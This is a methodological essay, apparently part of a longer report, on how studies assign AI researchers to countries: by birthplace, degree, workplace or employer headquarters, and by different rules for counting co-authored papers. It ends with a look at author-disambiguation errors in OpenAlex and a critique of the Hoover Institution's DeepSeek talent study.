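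For the foreign-born or foreign-educated people on CSET's lists, the first degree is an excellent substitute for birthplace. It may be a worse one for younger researchers. Most of the people in CSET's group were over 45, and when they were students, Chinese researchers usually came to the United States for graduate school. The Institute of International Education counted roughly 10,000 Chinese undergraduates in the United States in the mid-2000s and nearly 150,000 in 2019. Some of those students now publish at NeurIPS, and the first-degree rule assigns them to the United States. If their share of authors is growing, the rule understates China's contribution by more each year.

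CSET's category is also better for measuring how far America depends on foreigners than for identifying which countries supply them. Someone born in Taiwan with a British degree is clearly foreign-born or foreign-educated, but an analyst still has to pick a country. CSET therefore labels its list of countries as estimates. It counts nine researchers from Taiwan separately, whereas a looser definition of Chinese origin might add them to China's 50.

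### The case for and against the doctorate

Doctoral students learn to choose a problem, run experiments and write papers, which is much of what AI researchers do. Counting doctorates is therefore a sensible way to credit countries for producing researchers and not just graduates.

The data are also good, at least for the United States. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* draws on ProQuest's database of dissertations, and its totals closely match the Survey of Earned Doctorates by year, university and subject. A language model used the dissertations' titles and abstracts to identify which graduates worked on AI.

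There is also evidence that the training country continues to benefit from graduates who leave. The same study used patent citations to measure who uses their research. American patent owners made about 70 percent of the citations to emigrants' work from before they left and about 50 percent of the citations to their later work. The destination country's share rose from 2 percent to 10 percent. If credit should go to the country that benefits, this supports counting emigrants toward the country where they earned their doctorate.

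The main objection to assigning researchers to the country where they attended graduate school is that doctoral students already have 16 or more years of education, often from another country. MacroPolo found that nearly 60 percent of the Chinese-born authors at the 2018 conference had attended graduate school in the United States and 35 percent in China. If those shares are applied to the 955 authors counted as Chinese, about 570 would count as American and 330 as Chinese, and China's share of the conference would fall from 25 percent to about 9 percent. These figures are rough because the shares come from about 60 people and "graduate school" includes master's degrees, but the drop is far larger than the sampling error.

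The same pattern appears among Meta's 11 recruits. Seven were born in China, but almost all 11 have doctorates from US universities.

The disagreement is about how much of a researcher's ability comes from the doctorate and how much the student already had when admitted. If Stanford admits the best graduates of Tsinghua, many of them will do well, and a count of doctorates credits Stanford for both its teaching and its admissions. Separating these effects would require following similar students who went to different places or stayed at home. Conference samples can't be used for this because they include only people who succeeded.

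*Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from NSDPI, a policy institute at the University of Virginia, analysed where top AI researchers trained and concluded that the United States was training a shrinking share of them. That share could have fallen because American universities got worse, because fewer foreign students came, or because other countries expanded faster. A government would respond differently to each cause.

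The doctorate rule also leaves some cases unclear. Many NeurIPS authors are still doctoral students, so an analyst has to count unfinished degrees or exclude them. Others never took a doctorate. The treatment of Hong Kong also affects the results. MacroPolo counted institutions headquartered there as Chinese in 2018, which makes Kaiming He's Hong Kong doctorate Chinese, while a study that lists Hong Kong separately would credit it to neither China nor the United States.

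### First affiliation as academic origin

Researchers studying millions of scientists can't look up every CV, so they infer origin from publication records. In *The many faces of mobility*, Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues (2018) assigned nearly 16 million authors to the country of the affiliation on their first publication. They called this a researcher's "academic origin", meaning the country where the person probably trained, and distinguished it from birthplace and nationality.

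The proxy's great advantage is that it is almost always available, but it depends on how early people publish. Suppose the ten invented researchers from the first section all published their first papers as doctoral students. Their academic origins would then match their doctorates, with 30 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. If nos. 4 and 5 had instead published as undergraduates in China, before leaving, the shares would be 50 percent in China and 40 percent in the United States, even though no one's education had changed. A trend in academic origin can therefore come from more undergraduates publishing, even if people study in the same places as before.

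The method can also assign the wrong origin to researchers who began publishing before 2008. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues used the Web of Science, a large publication database, which began linking authors to their particular affiliations that year. Its records of earlier papers by authors in Beijing and Boston did not show who worked where, so a scientist who moved from Beijing to Boston in 2003 may appear to have started in Boston. The method also gives a person two countries of origin if their papers in the first year list affiliations in both, so national totals can add up to more than the number of researchers. If the database splits one person's papers between two profiles, each profile gets its own origin.

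Affiliation records can still correct a loose claim about education. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek researchers with known affiliations, or 53.5 percent, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Some of the other 126 may have studied only in China and gone abroad for a job or a visit. But 80 researchers had held a US affiliation, and 13 had spent at least five years in the United States, long enough for a doctorate. Brookings had described the team as educated entirely in China, but "mostly" would have been safer than "entirely".

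### Which proxy to use

For education policy, researchers should be assigned to the country where they took the degree that the policy concerns. First degrees allow comparisons between individual universities. According to 凤凰网, *The Economist* found that nine of the ten most common universities for the first degrees of NeurIPS 2025 authors were Chinese, with Tsinghua accounting for 4 percent of all authors and MIT for 1 percent. A ministry reviewing its doctoral programmes should count doctorates, but also report how many of those graduates took their first degrees abroad. For school reform, the country of secondary school would be the right measure if enough people listed it.

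Measuring dependence on immigration calls for individual records of citizenship and visas. When these are unavailable, CSET's category is the best substitute because it includes people who arrived as undergraduates as well as those who came later. A foreign first degree is an acceptable second choice, though it usually gives a slight undercount. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 31 percent of the 2019 authors at US institutions had taken their first degrees in the United States, so 69 percent were foreign-educated by this measure. The doctorate is a bad choice here because it would count most of the immigrants as Americans.

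To forecast the future supply of researchers, we need a proxy that can be compared with the number of current students, and only the country of first degree allows this easily. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, according to 凤凰网, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Among NeurIPS 2025 authors, the ratio of Chinese to American first degrees is 4.4 to 1. These ratios are not directly comparable, because many of the authors graduated years before 2020 and most science graduates never work on AI. A better forecast would count only authors who are still students or have just graduated, since a professor's first degree reflects the universities of 20 or 30 years ago.

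## Assigning a country of work and dividing shared papers

Researchers can change jobs, and some hold two at once, whereas the country of their first degree is fixed. Assigning a country of work therefore requires decisions that a study of origins does not. An analyst has to choose between the employer's head office and the researcher's workplace, decide whether to include students, and decide how to divide a paper whose authors work in several countries.

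### Who moves between headquarters and location

The headquarters rule and the location rule give different results only for people who work outside their employer's home country. The table shows which country each rule assigns them to. The last column gives the change in the American lead over China, in number of researchers, when an analyst switches one such person from the headquarters rule to the location rule.

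| Workplace | Headquarters rule | Location rule | Change in US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia, Beijing | US | China | −2 |
| Google DeepMind, London | US | UK | −1 |
| Google, Zurich | US | Switzerland | −1 |
| A Chinese company's laboratory in Seattle | China | US | +2 |
| A Chinese company's laboratory in London | China | UK | +1 |

Some employers are hard to place under either rule. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* mentions a recruiter at NeurIPS 2025 with offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing. All its staff would count toward the country of its head office under the headquarters rule, but they would be split between the United States and China under the location rule.

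In its study of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo assigned researchers to the country where their employer had its headquarters, so Microsoft's Beijing staff counted as American. It concluded that most Chinese-born authors with American graduate degrees went on to work in the United States, but its evidence was that 11 of the 14 it had traced worked for American institutions. If one of the 11 was at Microsoft in Beijing, the share working in the United States would be 71 percent instead of 79.

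MacroPolo's next study, of the 2019 conference, used headquarters for the American total and location for China-educated authors. Nobody has published the American total under both rules, but two other figures allow a rough guess at the difference. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 27 percent of the authors at American institutions were China-educated. MacroPolo calculated that the United States would lose 29 percent of its researchers if everyone of Chinese origin had to leave. If MacroPolo used location, that could explain its higher percentage, because its American total would exclude the staff of American laboratories in Europe, few of whom probably studied in China.

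The sample had exactly 100 China-educated authors at institutions with American headquarters. If they were 27 percent of the total, the total was about 370, and if they were 29 percent, it was about 345. The difference of 25 people would be 4 percent of the sample, though rounding in the two percentages allows anything from 13 to 38 people. MacroPolo did not state which rule its calculation used. Still, the unexplained revision to the American share for 2022, from 42 to 46 percent, was also 4 points.

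The headquarters rule lowers Europe's count more than China's because, as MacroPolo found, most of Europe's top researchers outside universities work for American companies. State of European Tech's *Where do top-tier AI researchers work today?* (2020) reported that 22 percent of leading AI researchers had studied in Europe but only 14 percent worked there, which it called a leakage of a third of the region's talent. Because its figures use headquarters, a Cambridge graduate who joins DeepMind and never leaves England counts as a loss to Europe and a gain to the United States.

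If 20 of the 25 people in the rough estimate worked in Europe, the location rule would raise Europe's share of the workforce from 14 to 17 percent. The leakage would fall from 8 percentage points to 5, or from a third of Europe's talent to a quarter. Europe would still be losing researchers, but an agency trying to bring them home would have fewer to recruit.

### Why one group has two figures

MacroPolo reported that 34 percent of China-educated authors at the 2019 conference were physically in China. Sheehan and Zhuang, using the same dataset, reported that 37 percent were at Chinese institutions. Both gave 56 percent for the United States, and neither explained why their figures for China differed.

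The gap between 34 and 37 percent is about five people. If the 100 authors at American institutions were 56 percent of the China-educated group, the group had about 179 people, so 34 percent is 61 people and 37 percent is 66.

Microsoft's Beijing laboratory can't explain why China's share is lower by location than by institution. Its staff count toward China by location but toward the United States by institution, because Microsoft has its headquarters there, so they would make China's share higher by location. Chinese companies' laboratories in the United States would make it lower, but they would also make the American share higher by location than by institution, and that share is 56 percent by both methods.

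The five people probably worked in places classified as outside both countries, but at institutions that Sheehan and Zhuang counted as Chinese. Hong Kong is the most likely place. MacroPolo counted Hong Kong institutions as Chinese in its 2018 study. If its chart of locations for 2019 listed Hong Kong separately, a few university researchers there would account for the gap. People working in Canada or Britain for Chinese companies would have the same effect.

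The totals also suggest that the 37 percent figure is based on a broader definition of a Chinese institution. China-educated authors were 29 percent of the sample, and 37 percent of 29 is 10.7. MacroPolo gave a smaller share, 10.6 percent, for all authors at Chinese institutions, including those educated elsewhere. Rounding could explain the difference, but only if almost nobody at a Chinese institution had a foreign first degree.

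### Students, second jobs and old addresses

MacroPolo counted graduate students in the workforce of the country where they were studying. It calculated that cancelling the visas of all international students would have removed more than 60 percent of the top-tier students in the United States and nearly 20 percent of all its top-tier researchers. Students must therefore have been a little under a third of the top-tier researchers in the United States.

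Leaving students out would not have changed the ranking in 2019. MacroPolo estimated that Chinese students made up 32 percent of the top-tier students in the United States, and that their return would more than triple the number of top-tier students in China. China therefore had fewer than half as many top-tier students as there were top-tier Chinese students in the United States. Without students, the American lead over China would have fallen from 5.6 to 1 to between about 3.7 to 1 and 5.3 to 1.

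Excluding students could now move the United States ahead of China. *The Economist* reported, using Digital Science's data, that 47 percent of China's AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. If the same shares apply to the Carnegie Endowment sample, which has 4,174 people in China and 3,514 in the United States, removing students would leave about 2,210 in China and 2,460 in the United States.

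This calculation is only an illustration, because the student shares describe AI researchers in general and not NeurIPS authors, who probably include a larger share of students in both countries. With students excluded, the United States would lead whenever the non-student share of China's group was less than 84 percent of the non-student share of America's. Anyone who reports a Chinese lead by workplace should therefore also report the comparison without students.

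A measure of current research has to include students, because they do much of the experimental work behind conference papers. But counting them as part of the settled workforce overstates the workforce of countries with large doctoral programmes, because many students will leave the country when they graduate.

People with two jobs are a smaller problem but harder to classify. AI World, a website that ranks institutions at NeurIPS, noted that many leading authors now combine academic posts with other work. Kaiming He's two employers are both American, so his country is the same whichever job an analyst picks. An Oxford professor with a part-time post at DeepMind in London is assigned to Britain under the location rule, but under the headquarters rule the DeepMind job would move them to the United States, where its parent company is based.

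Sheehan and Zhuang settled such cases by hand. They used the affiliation under which a person published new research, and if someone published under both, they checked personal websites to decide which was the main one. This is sensible for 100 people, but it may favour universities, because a professor whose company work stays secret will publish only under the university's name.

Studies of many thousands of people need an automatic rule for assigning countries. Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, used OpenAlex to reconstruct the careers of 157,470 researchers who had worked in India. When a paper listed more than one affiliation for a researcher, as about 10 percent did, they used the first. The rule can distort national totals in their data only through these papers, and many of them list affiliations within one country.

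The rule was checked on Muniyandi Sankaralingam, who left a postdoctoral post in Seoul in 2018 for the National Institute of Technology in Calicut. His 2019 paper listed both institutions, with Calicut first, so the rule correctly placed him in India. If he had listed Seoul first, the rule would have kept him in South Korea for longer.

The same career shows how affiliations lag behind moves. Sankaralingam's post in Seoul began in 2014, but his reconstructed record doesn't place him there until November 2015. Siraj and colleagues recorded a move only when the new institution appeared on two consecutive papers. This rule keeps short visits from counting as emigration, but it also delays the recorded date of every real move.

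Conference samples have a shorter lag. Authors submitted papers to NeurIPS 2025 in May 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment published its results sixteen months later, in September 2026. Of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 to 2025, 13 left for institutions outside the United States, or about two a year. At that rate, affiliations sixteen months old would put about 3 percent of the group in the wrong country. The error is probably larger for students, who are about to look for jobs.

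Some analysts correct for recent moves, which can make a sample inconsistent. MacroPolo found that all ten Chinese-born authors of oral presentations at the 2018 conference were at American institutions "or are about to join them". Under that description, someone who has accepted an American job but is still based in Beijing counts as working in the United States. The correction is harmless if analysts apply it to everyone, but the future jobs of famous researchers are easier to find out about than those of other researchers.

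### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is part of China but has its own immigration system, and its universities recruit from around the world. Analysts who count it with the mainland can get quite different results from those who list it separately, because it produces a lot of AI research for its size.

The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* describes computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy's tally of more than 5,000 papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference. Among the 50 institutions with the most papers, mainland China had about 44 percent of the total, the United States about 32 percent and Hong Kong 7.7 percent. Some social media users concluded that China and Hong Kong together produced more than half of the conference's papers.

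Lopushanskyy's chart gave each institution one credit for every paper on which it appeared, so the combined 51.7 percent for the mainland and Hong Kong is a share of credits, not papers. A paper by researchers at Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong counted once for the mainland and once for Hong Kong, so adding the two shares counts it twice. The shares also leave out every institution below the top 50.

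Whether to combine Hong Kong with mainland China depends on the research question. The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export controls since 2020, so a study of who can obtain advanced American chips should combine the two. A study of where foreign researchers choose to live should count them separately, since a researcher from India may consider a job in Hong Kong but not one in Hefei.

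### Three ways to credit a shared paper

Lopushanskyy counts papers, and those with authors in several countries need a separate rule. Suppose a paper has *n* authors, *a* of whom work in a particular country.

- **Full counting** gives the country 1 credit if *a* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.
- **Fractional counting** gives it *a*/*n* of a credit.
- **First-author counting** gives it 1 credit if the first author works there, and 0 otherwise.

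A country's total is the sum of its credits over all papers. Fractional counting can also divide an author's credit equally among their *k* affiliations, so that each gets 1/(*n* × *k*) of the credit for a paper with *n* authors.

The OECD's online observatory of AI policy offers both full and fractional counts of papers. Its methodological note, *OpenAlex*, gives the example of a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France. Fractional counting gives the United States 4/6 of the paper and China and France 1/6 each, while full counting gives each country one paper.

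Analysts can also divide the paper among institutions instead of authors, as Lopushanskyy did in another version of his tally. The table applies five methods to the OECD's example. It assumes that the four American authors come from two universities, that the other two authors have one institution each, and that the French author is listed first.

| Method | US | China | France | Total credits | US share |
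|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, one credit per country | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Full, one credit per institution | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Fractional, by author | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 67% |
| Fractional, by institution | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| First author | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Under full counting, the number of credits grows faster than the number of papers, because papers now have more authors and more papers have authors from several countries. With the same number of papers, the sum of national totals would rise by half if the average paper went from one country to 1.5. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses fractional counting for this reason and calls it the gold standard.

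Fractional counting still depends on knowing the authors' affiliations. According to the OECD, OpenAlex has them for only about 51 percent of AI publications. If China or the United States accounts for a larger share of the remaining papers than of the known ones, dividing the known papers precisely will not correct the national shares.

Company data often use full counting by institution. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) kept a dataset of companies' AI research until May 2026. ETO's *Documentation* gives the example of a paper with two authors from Microsoft, one from the University of Texas and one from Pfizer, which counts as one paper for Microsoft and one for Pfizer. Each company's total is correct, but an analyst who adds up the totals for American companies will count this paper twice. The dataset also lists companies by the country of their headquarters and credits most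 subsidiaries' papers to the parent, so totals by country reflect where companies have their headquarters.

Lopushanskyy's three rankings show how much the method can change the result. When each institution on a paper received one credit, mainland China's share was 44 percent and the United States' was 32 percent. When he split each paper among its institutions, the United States had 28.3 percent and mainland China 28.1 percent. Chinese papers may list more institutions each, which would earn China extra credits under the first method only. But the two sets of shares aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only the top 50 institutions and the second seems to cover all of them. If American papers come more often from universities outside the top 50, adding those universities would raise the United States' share under any method. Lopushanskyy published the full dataset, so someone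 could separate the effect of the counting method from the effect of including more institutions.

Hong Kong almost certainly had more than 0.2 percent, so including it would put China ahead even in the fractional count.

The counting method can also change a company's rank. In AI World's ranking of institutions at NeurIPS 2025, as reported by KrASIA, Tsinghua came first and Google second. In the Carnegie Endowment's ranking, Peking University came first and Google seventh. The Carnegie Endowment kept the methods of MacroPolo, which had ranked institutions by a fractional count of authors. A likely reason for the difference is that Google employees often join papers written mostly at universities. A paper with one Google author among seven gives the company a whole credit in a full count but a seventh of a credit in a fractional one.

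### First authors at NeurIPS 2025

*The Economist* ranked countries at the 2025 conference by first author. It counted 2,152 papers with first authors in China, 1,810 in the United States and 244 in South Korea, which came third. It was the first year in which China had more first authors than either the United States or Europe. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that reprinted the chart, specifies that the country is where the first author works, so this is a location count.

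In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author is often the head of the laboratory. First-author counting therefore favours countries with many doctoral students, even if their supervisors or funding are elsewhere. It is also quick, because an analyst looks up only one person per paper. Tsinghua appeared on 332 papers at ICLR but supplied the first author of only 174, so nearly half of the papers that a full count credits to it had first authors from other institutions.

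The entries in *The Economist*'s chart add up to 5,763 papers, 60 fewer than the Carnegie Endowment's total for the conference. The chart has no entry for Hong Kong, whose universities publish far more than 60 papers at a conference of this size, so *The Economist* must have counted most of those papers as Chinese.

The ICLR tally gives a rough idea of how many of China's first authors worked in Hong Kong. Hong Kong had 7.7 percent of that tally and the mainland had 44 percent, so Hong Kong made up 15 percent of the two combined. Taking 15 percent off China's 2,152 papers removes about 320 and leaves 1,830, which is 20 more than the United States. The true reduction is probably smaller, because Hong Kong's few research universities are mostly in the top 50, while many mainland universities are not. Even so, much of China's lead of 342 first authors probably comes from Hong Kong.

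### Samples of papers and large teams

Talent studies usually count people instead of papers, but several find those people by sampling papers and looking up every author. A paper with 12 authors then affects the national shares three times as much as a paper with four. Suppose a sample contains ten Chinese papers with 12 authors each and ten American papers with four each. Each country has half of the papers and half of the first authors, but China has 120 of the 160 authors, or 75 percent. Weighting each author by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of authors on the paper, is the same as fractional counting and gives each country 50 percent.

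A count of people should give larger teams more weight. This weighting becomes a problem when readers treat the result as a measure of research output, or when the same names recur. *The Economist*'s sample averaged 6.7 authors per paper, which implies about 39,000 author listings across the conference's 5,823 papers. The Carnegie Endowment counted 25,677 authors, which suggests that each appeared on about 1.5 papers on average. Large laboratories whose members sign one another's papers will be overrepresented in those listings relative to their headcount, unless the analyst removes repeated names or samples from a list of people.

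A very large team can also distort a sample by chance. *The Economist* sampled 600 papers, about a tenth of the conference, so any given paper had about one chance in ten of being drawn. One more paper, with 100 authors who all worked in China, would have raised China's share of the sample from 37 to 38.5 percent.

Teams have grown a great deal since MacroPolo's 2019 sample, which had 3.9 authors per paper. If Chinese teams had grown faster than American ones, China's share of authors would have risen even if its share of papers had not. The 2025 figures suggest no large difference in team size between the two countries. China has 37 percent of papers by first author and 37 percent of all authors, while the United States has 31 and 32 percent. No similar comparison exists for 2019, so different rates of growth may still have affected the trend.

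### Choosing a rule for the question

Analysts studying legal control should assign researchers to the country where their employer has its headquarters. A company's head office decides what its foreign laboratories work on and who may use its computers, and the home government has the most power over the head office. The host country's employment and data laws still apply, so an American company's laboratory in a rival country is less firmly under American control than its laboratory in Ohio.

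Assigning researchers to the country where they work is better for studying local know-how than assigning them to the country where their employer is headquartered. The headquarters rule gives China no credit for "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", because its four authors wrote it at the Beijing laboratory of Microsoft, a US company. Only Kaiming He later moved to the United States. Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun went on to work for Chinese companies and took their experience with them.

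The method of dividing papers should also fit the question. Full counting suits questions about how much research a country takes part in, and fractional counting suits questions about how much of that research the country's researchers did. First-author counting is better for identifying who led the work, though many of the leaders will be students.

To study exposure to visa policy, analysts need data on researchers' location, citizenship and student status. Counting researchers by their employer's headquarters includes Microsoft's employees in Beijing, who don't need American visas. Counting by location leaves them out but doesn't distinguish citizens from visa holders. Students should be counted separately because governments often restrict student visas without restricting other researchers' visas. 凤凰网 reports that Damien Ma has urged the United States to withdraw an order from President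 Trump's first term that limits entry by Chinese graduate students. According to MacroPolo's 2019 figures, removing every Chinese student would have reduced the number of top-tier researchers in America by about a tenth, compared with 29 percent for removing everyone of Chinese origin.

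## Tracing careers through publication records

A conference programme shows where researchers work at one moment. To learn who left a country and who came back, an analyst needs career histories, and for more than a few hundred people the usual source is a publication database. The hardest part of using one is author disambiguation, or deciding which papers under a name belong to the same person.

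### From a name to a career

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Wang Wei, an author of an AI paper, has ever worked in the United States. There are four steps:

1. Match the name to an author profile, the database's list of all the papers it attributes to one person.
2. Read the affiliations on those papers year by year.
3. Map each institution to a country.
4. Infer moves from the changes. If Wang's papers come from Beijing until 2019, from Michigan in 2020 and 2021, and from Beijing again after that, Wang went abroad and returned.

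OpenAlex builds its profiles automatically. According to its help page *Disambiguation*, its model compares names, co-authors, institutions, research topics and citations. It also uses ORCID, a free identifier that researchers can register and attach to their papers.

Errors can enter at every step. The second step depends on the order of the papers, and Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found the wrong publication year in OpenAlex for 162 of the 463 papers they examined. Missing country codes for institutions can affect the third step, and OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) listed them among the faults still to fix.

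Errors in the first step do the most damage because the other three steps build on it. A merged profile combines the papers of two or more people. If it joins a Wang Wei in Beijing to a Wang Wei in Michigan, the two appear in the data as one person who emigrated. If both keep publishing, their papers alternate, so that person appears to move back and forth across the Pacific.

A split profile spreads one person's papers over several records. If Wang's Michigan papers are in one profile and the Beijing papers in another, each profile seems to belong to someone who never moved. Disambiguation models use institutions, co-authors and topics to match papers to people. A move abroad changes a researcher's institution and co-authors at the same time, and sometimes the topic too, so migrants' profiles are especially likely to be split.

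The two-paper rule that Siraj and colleagues used to filter out brief visits removes a single stray paper but not a namesake's long publication record.

### Precision and recall

Researchers test author profiles by comparing them with lists of papers that people, or more recently AI tools, have checked. For each scholar, Zhao and Chen count the papers the scholar wrote (*a*), the papers in the database's profile (*b*), and the papers that appear in both (*c*).

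- **Precision** is *c*/*b*, the share of the papers in the profile that belong there. Merging lowers it.
- **Recall** is *c*/*a*, the share of the scholar's papers that the profile contains. Splitting lowers it.

If someone wrote 10 papers and their profile has 16, of which 8 are theirs, precision is 50 percent and recall is 80 percent.

Many careers can be wrong even when precision is high, because one misplaced paper is enough to add a country. If a profile contains 19 papers by a researcher in Shanghai and one by a namesake in Boston, its precision is 95 percent, but it wrongly adds the United States to the researcher's career. If every paper had an independent 5 percent chance of being in the wrong profile, about 64 percent of 20-paper profiles would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real mistakes tend to cluster in the profiles of people with common names, so the true share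 would be lower.

Database builders have to balance the risk of splitting one researcher's papers across several profiles against the risk of merging different people into one. Dimensions, the database behind Digital Science's counts, keeps records separate when in doubt and accepts that one researcher may have several profiles. Migration studies that use such a database will tend to miss real moves, while those that use a database quicker to combine records will tend to count moves that never happened.

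### Why romanised Chinese names collide

International databases mostly record Chinese names in pinyin, the standard romanisation, which drops the characters and usually the tone marks. She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, give the example of "Wang Wei", which can stand for three different names, 王伟, 王威 or 王维. Chinese names also rarely include a middle name or initial. About 2,000 Han family names are in use, but the 100 most common cover around 87 percent of the population.

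In the 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals that She and colleagues studied, the authors had 81,177 distinct names in Chinese characters but only 68,601 in pinyin.

Abbreviating first names makes researchers with similar names even harder to tell apart. In 2011, one database listed "Y. Wang" as the most prolific author in all of science, with 11 papers a day. Harzing (2026) argues in *The myth of the academic superstar* that most entries on one list of highly cited academics combine the records of people with the same name, in some cases dozens or even hundreds.

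Splitting can also happen when a doctoral student has two papers and few co-authors, which gives the model little evidence, or when an established scientist changes subject and looks like someone new. Software may also read the same name in two ways because family names come first in Chinese and last in English.

### How accurate the profiles are

She and colleagues ran the same disambiguation method twice on their physics papers, first with names in characters and text in Chinese, then with names in pinyin and text translated into English. The method treats two papers under the same name as one person's work if they share a co-author or an institution, cite one another, or have very similar content. Two native Chinese speakers checked 80 pairs of papers by hand. Precision was 1.0 with characters and 0.953 with pinyin, and recall was 0.80 with characters and 0.82 with pinyin.

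These results rest on very few cases, so they are weak evidence that pinyin does almost no harm. They are consistent with a sample in which 50 of the 80 pairs were truly by the same person. In such a sample, the method would have found 40 of the 50 using characters, with no false matches, and 41 using pinyin, with two false matches. Chance could easily produce a difference of two pairs.

A more serious limitation is that both names in every pair had the same characters, so the sample could not include a 王伟 and a 王威, whose names match only in pinyin. In the full set of papers, which is a better guide, the method found 106,411 different people with characters but 99,222 with pinyin, about 7 percent fewer. This comparison covers only Chinese journals in one science, and a worldwide database has many more people called Wang Wei who could be confused with one another.

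Zhao and Chen tested the author identifiers of OpenAlex and Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science. They took 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe who had recently been corresponding authors in leading journals, and used AI tools with web search to work out which papers each had written. In Clarivate's data, 147 of the Chinese scholars had more than one identifier, compared with 104 of the Americans. Forty identifiers covered more than one Chinese scholar, compared with five for Americans and 171 for Europeans. Zhao and Chen do not explain the European figure, but it means Chinese names can't be the only cause of merged identifiers.

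In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese scholars and 54 of the Americans had several profiles. Recall in information and electronics, the field closest to AI, was above 90 percent, but Zhao and Chen judged precision to be "not high" in any of the three regions. Their sample probably makes both databases look more accurate than they are, because they first removed every name linked to more than three email addresses, which would have excluded many of the most common Chinese names.

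In January 2026, OpenAlex promised to completely rewrite its author disambiguation by the end of March. By its next quarterly meeting, it had split about 3.2 million merged profiles but had not finished the rewrite. It found those profiles by looking for conflicting ORCID records, so it couldn't detect mergers of people who had never registered for ORCID. It still had other merged profiles to split, including some that combined people with completely different names.

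Users were still finding such profiles in May. In *Significant errors in author information*, a post on OpenAlex's user forum, Augustyn (2026) described a paper on metallic alloys by Miaosen Pang. One version of the data listed the author as "Marion Pang", and the profile also included someone else's biomedical research. Another user replied that anyone whose work depends on author records is right not to trust the data. A few users' complaints don't establish an error rate, but Augustyn's team had found several such errors after checking very few papers.

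### How a few merged profiles create many foreign careers

Let *p* be the share of researchers in a group who have really worked abroad, and let *m* be the share of the others whose profiles are merged with someone abroad. The share who seem to have worked abroad is then

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*.

If 10 percent of researchers actually worked abroad and 15 percent of the other profiles are merged, the data will show 10 + 0.15 × 90 = 23.5 percent working abroad. About 57 percent of these apparent migrants (13.5 / 23.5) never left. The error is this large because nine times as many people stayed as moved.

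Split profiles have the opposite effect, but they can't cancel the effect of merged profiles. Merging adds 13.5 points to the measured share of careers abroad. If splitting hid a fifth of the real careers abroad, the measured share would still be 21.5 percent. Even hiding all of them would remove only 10 points.

The same formula also gives the true share from the observed one. If a study finds that 24 percent of a group have worked in the United States, the true share is about 16 percent when *m* is 10 percent, 11 percent when *m* is 15 percent, and 5 percent when *m* is 20 percent. The 24 percent is hard to interpret without a rough estimate of *m*.

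### The DeepSeek study

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American systems, and people wanted to know where its researchers had trained. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution paper, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex data to find out. They listed the 223 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers, found profiles for 211 and affiliations for 201, and used software to reconstruct each person's career.

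Zegart and Johnston found that 111 of the 201 researchers, or 55 percent, had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. Another 49, or 24 percent, had at some point been affiliated with an American institution, and most of these had gone back to China. They concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers by itself and that American universities serve as stepping stones for many of the rest.

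The American institutions listed in the study's appendix give reason to doubt that it matched all the authors to the right people. According to the appendix, the places where DeepSeek authors worked in 2025 include Boston Children's Hospital, the healthcare provider Health First and the drug company Otsuka. Earlier ones include a cancer centre, Pfizer, Amgen and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers. An AI researcher can work with a hospital, but this many medical employers would be odd for the staff of a company that builds language models. They look more like the employers of biomedical researchers with the same names.

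The list also includes Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences, and ORCID, which issues the identifiers. These entries suggest a different fault, in which software may have mistaken a licence notice or an identifier printed beside an author's name for the name of an employer.

Hand-compiled biographies allow a more direct test. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, searched personal websites, LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar for 31 DeepSeek researchers and found the education of 22. All the core contributors to R1 whom he could trace had studied in China, if Hong Kong counts as China. An earlier version of the essay, College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, gives the degrees by name. That makes it possible to compare individual careers:

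| Researcher | Career in Zegart and Johnston | Education found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wenfeng Liang | Several moves between China and the US | Bachelor's and master's, Zhejiang |
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica | First degree, University of Science and Technology of China; doctorate, Tsinghua |
| Peiyi Wang | Boston College; stayed in the US | Tianjin University; doctorate, Peking |
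| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | First degree, Beihang; doctorate, Tsinghua |
| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon; Singapore | Doctorate, Peking |
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic; Microsoft Research in the UK | First degree and doctorate, Sun Yat-sen |
| Ruoyu Zhang | Began in the US, ended up in China | First degree and master's, Peking |
| Zhiyu Wu | Several moves between China and the US | First degree and master's, Peking |

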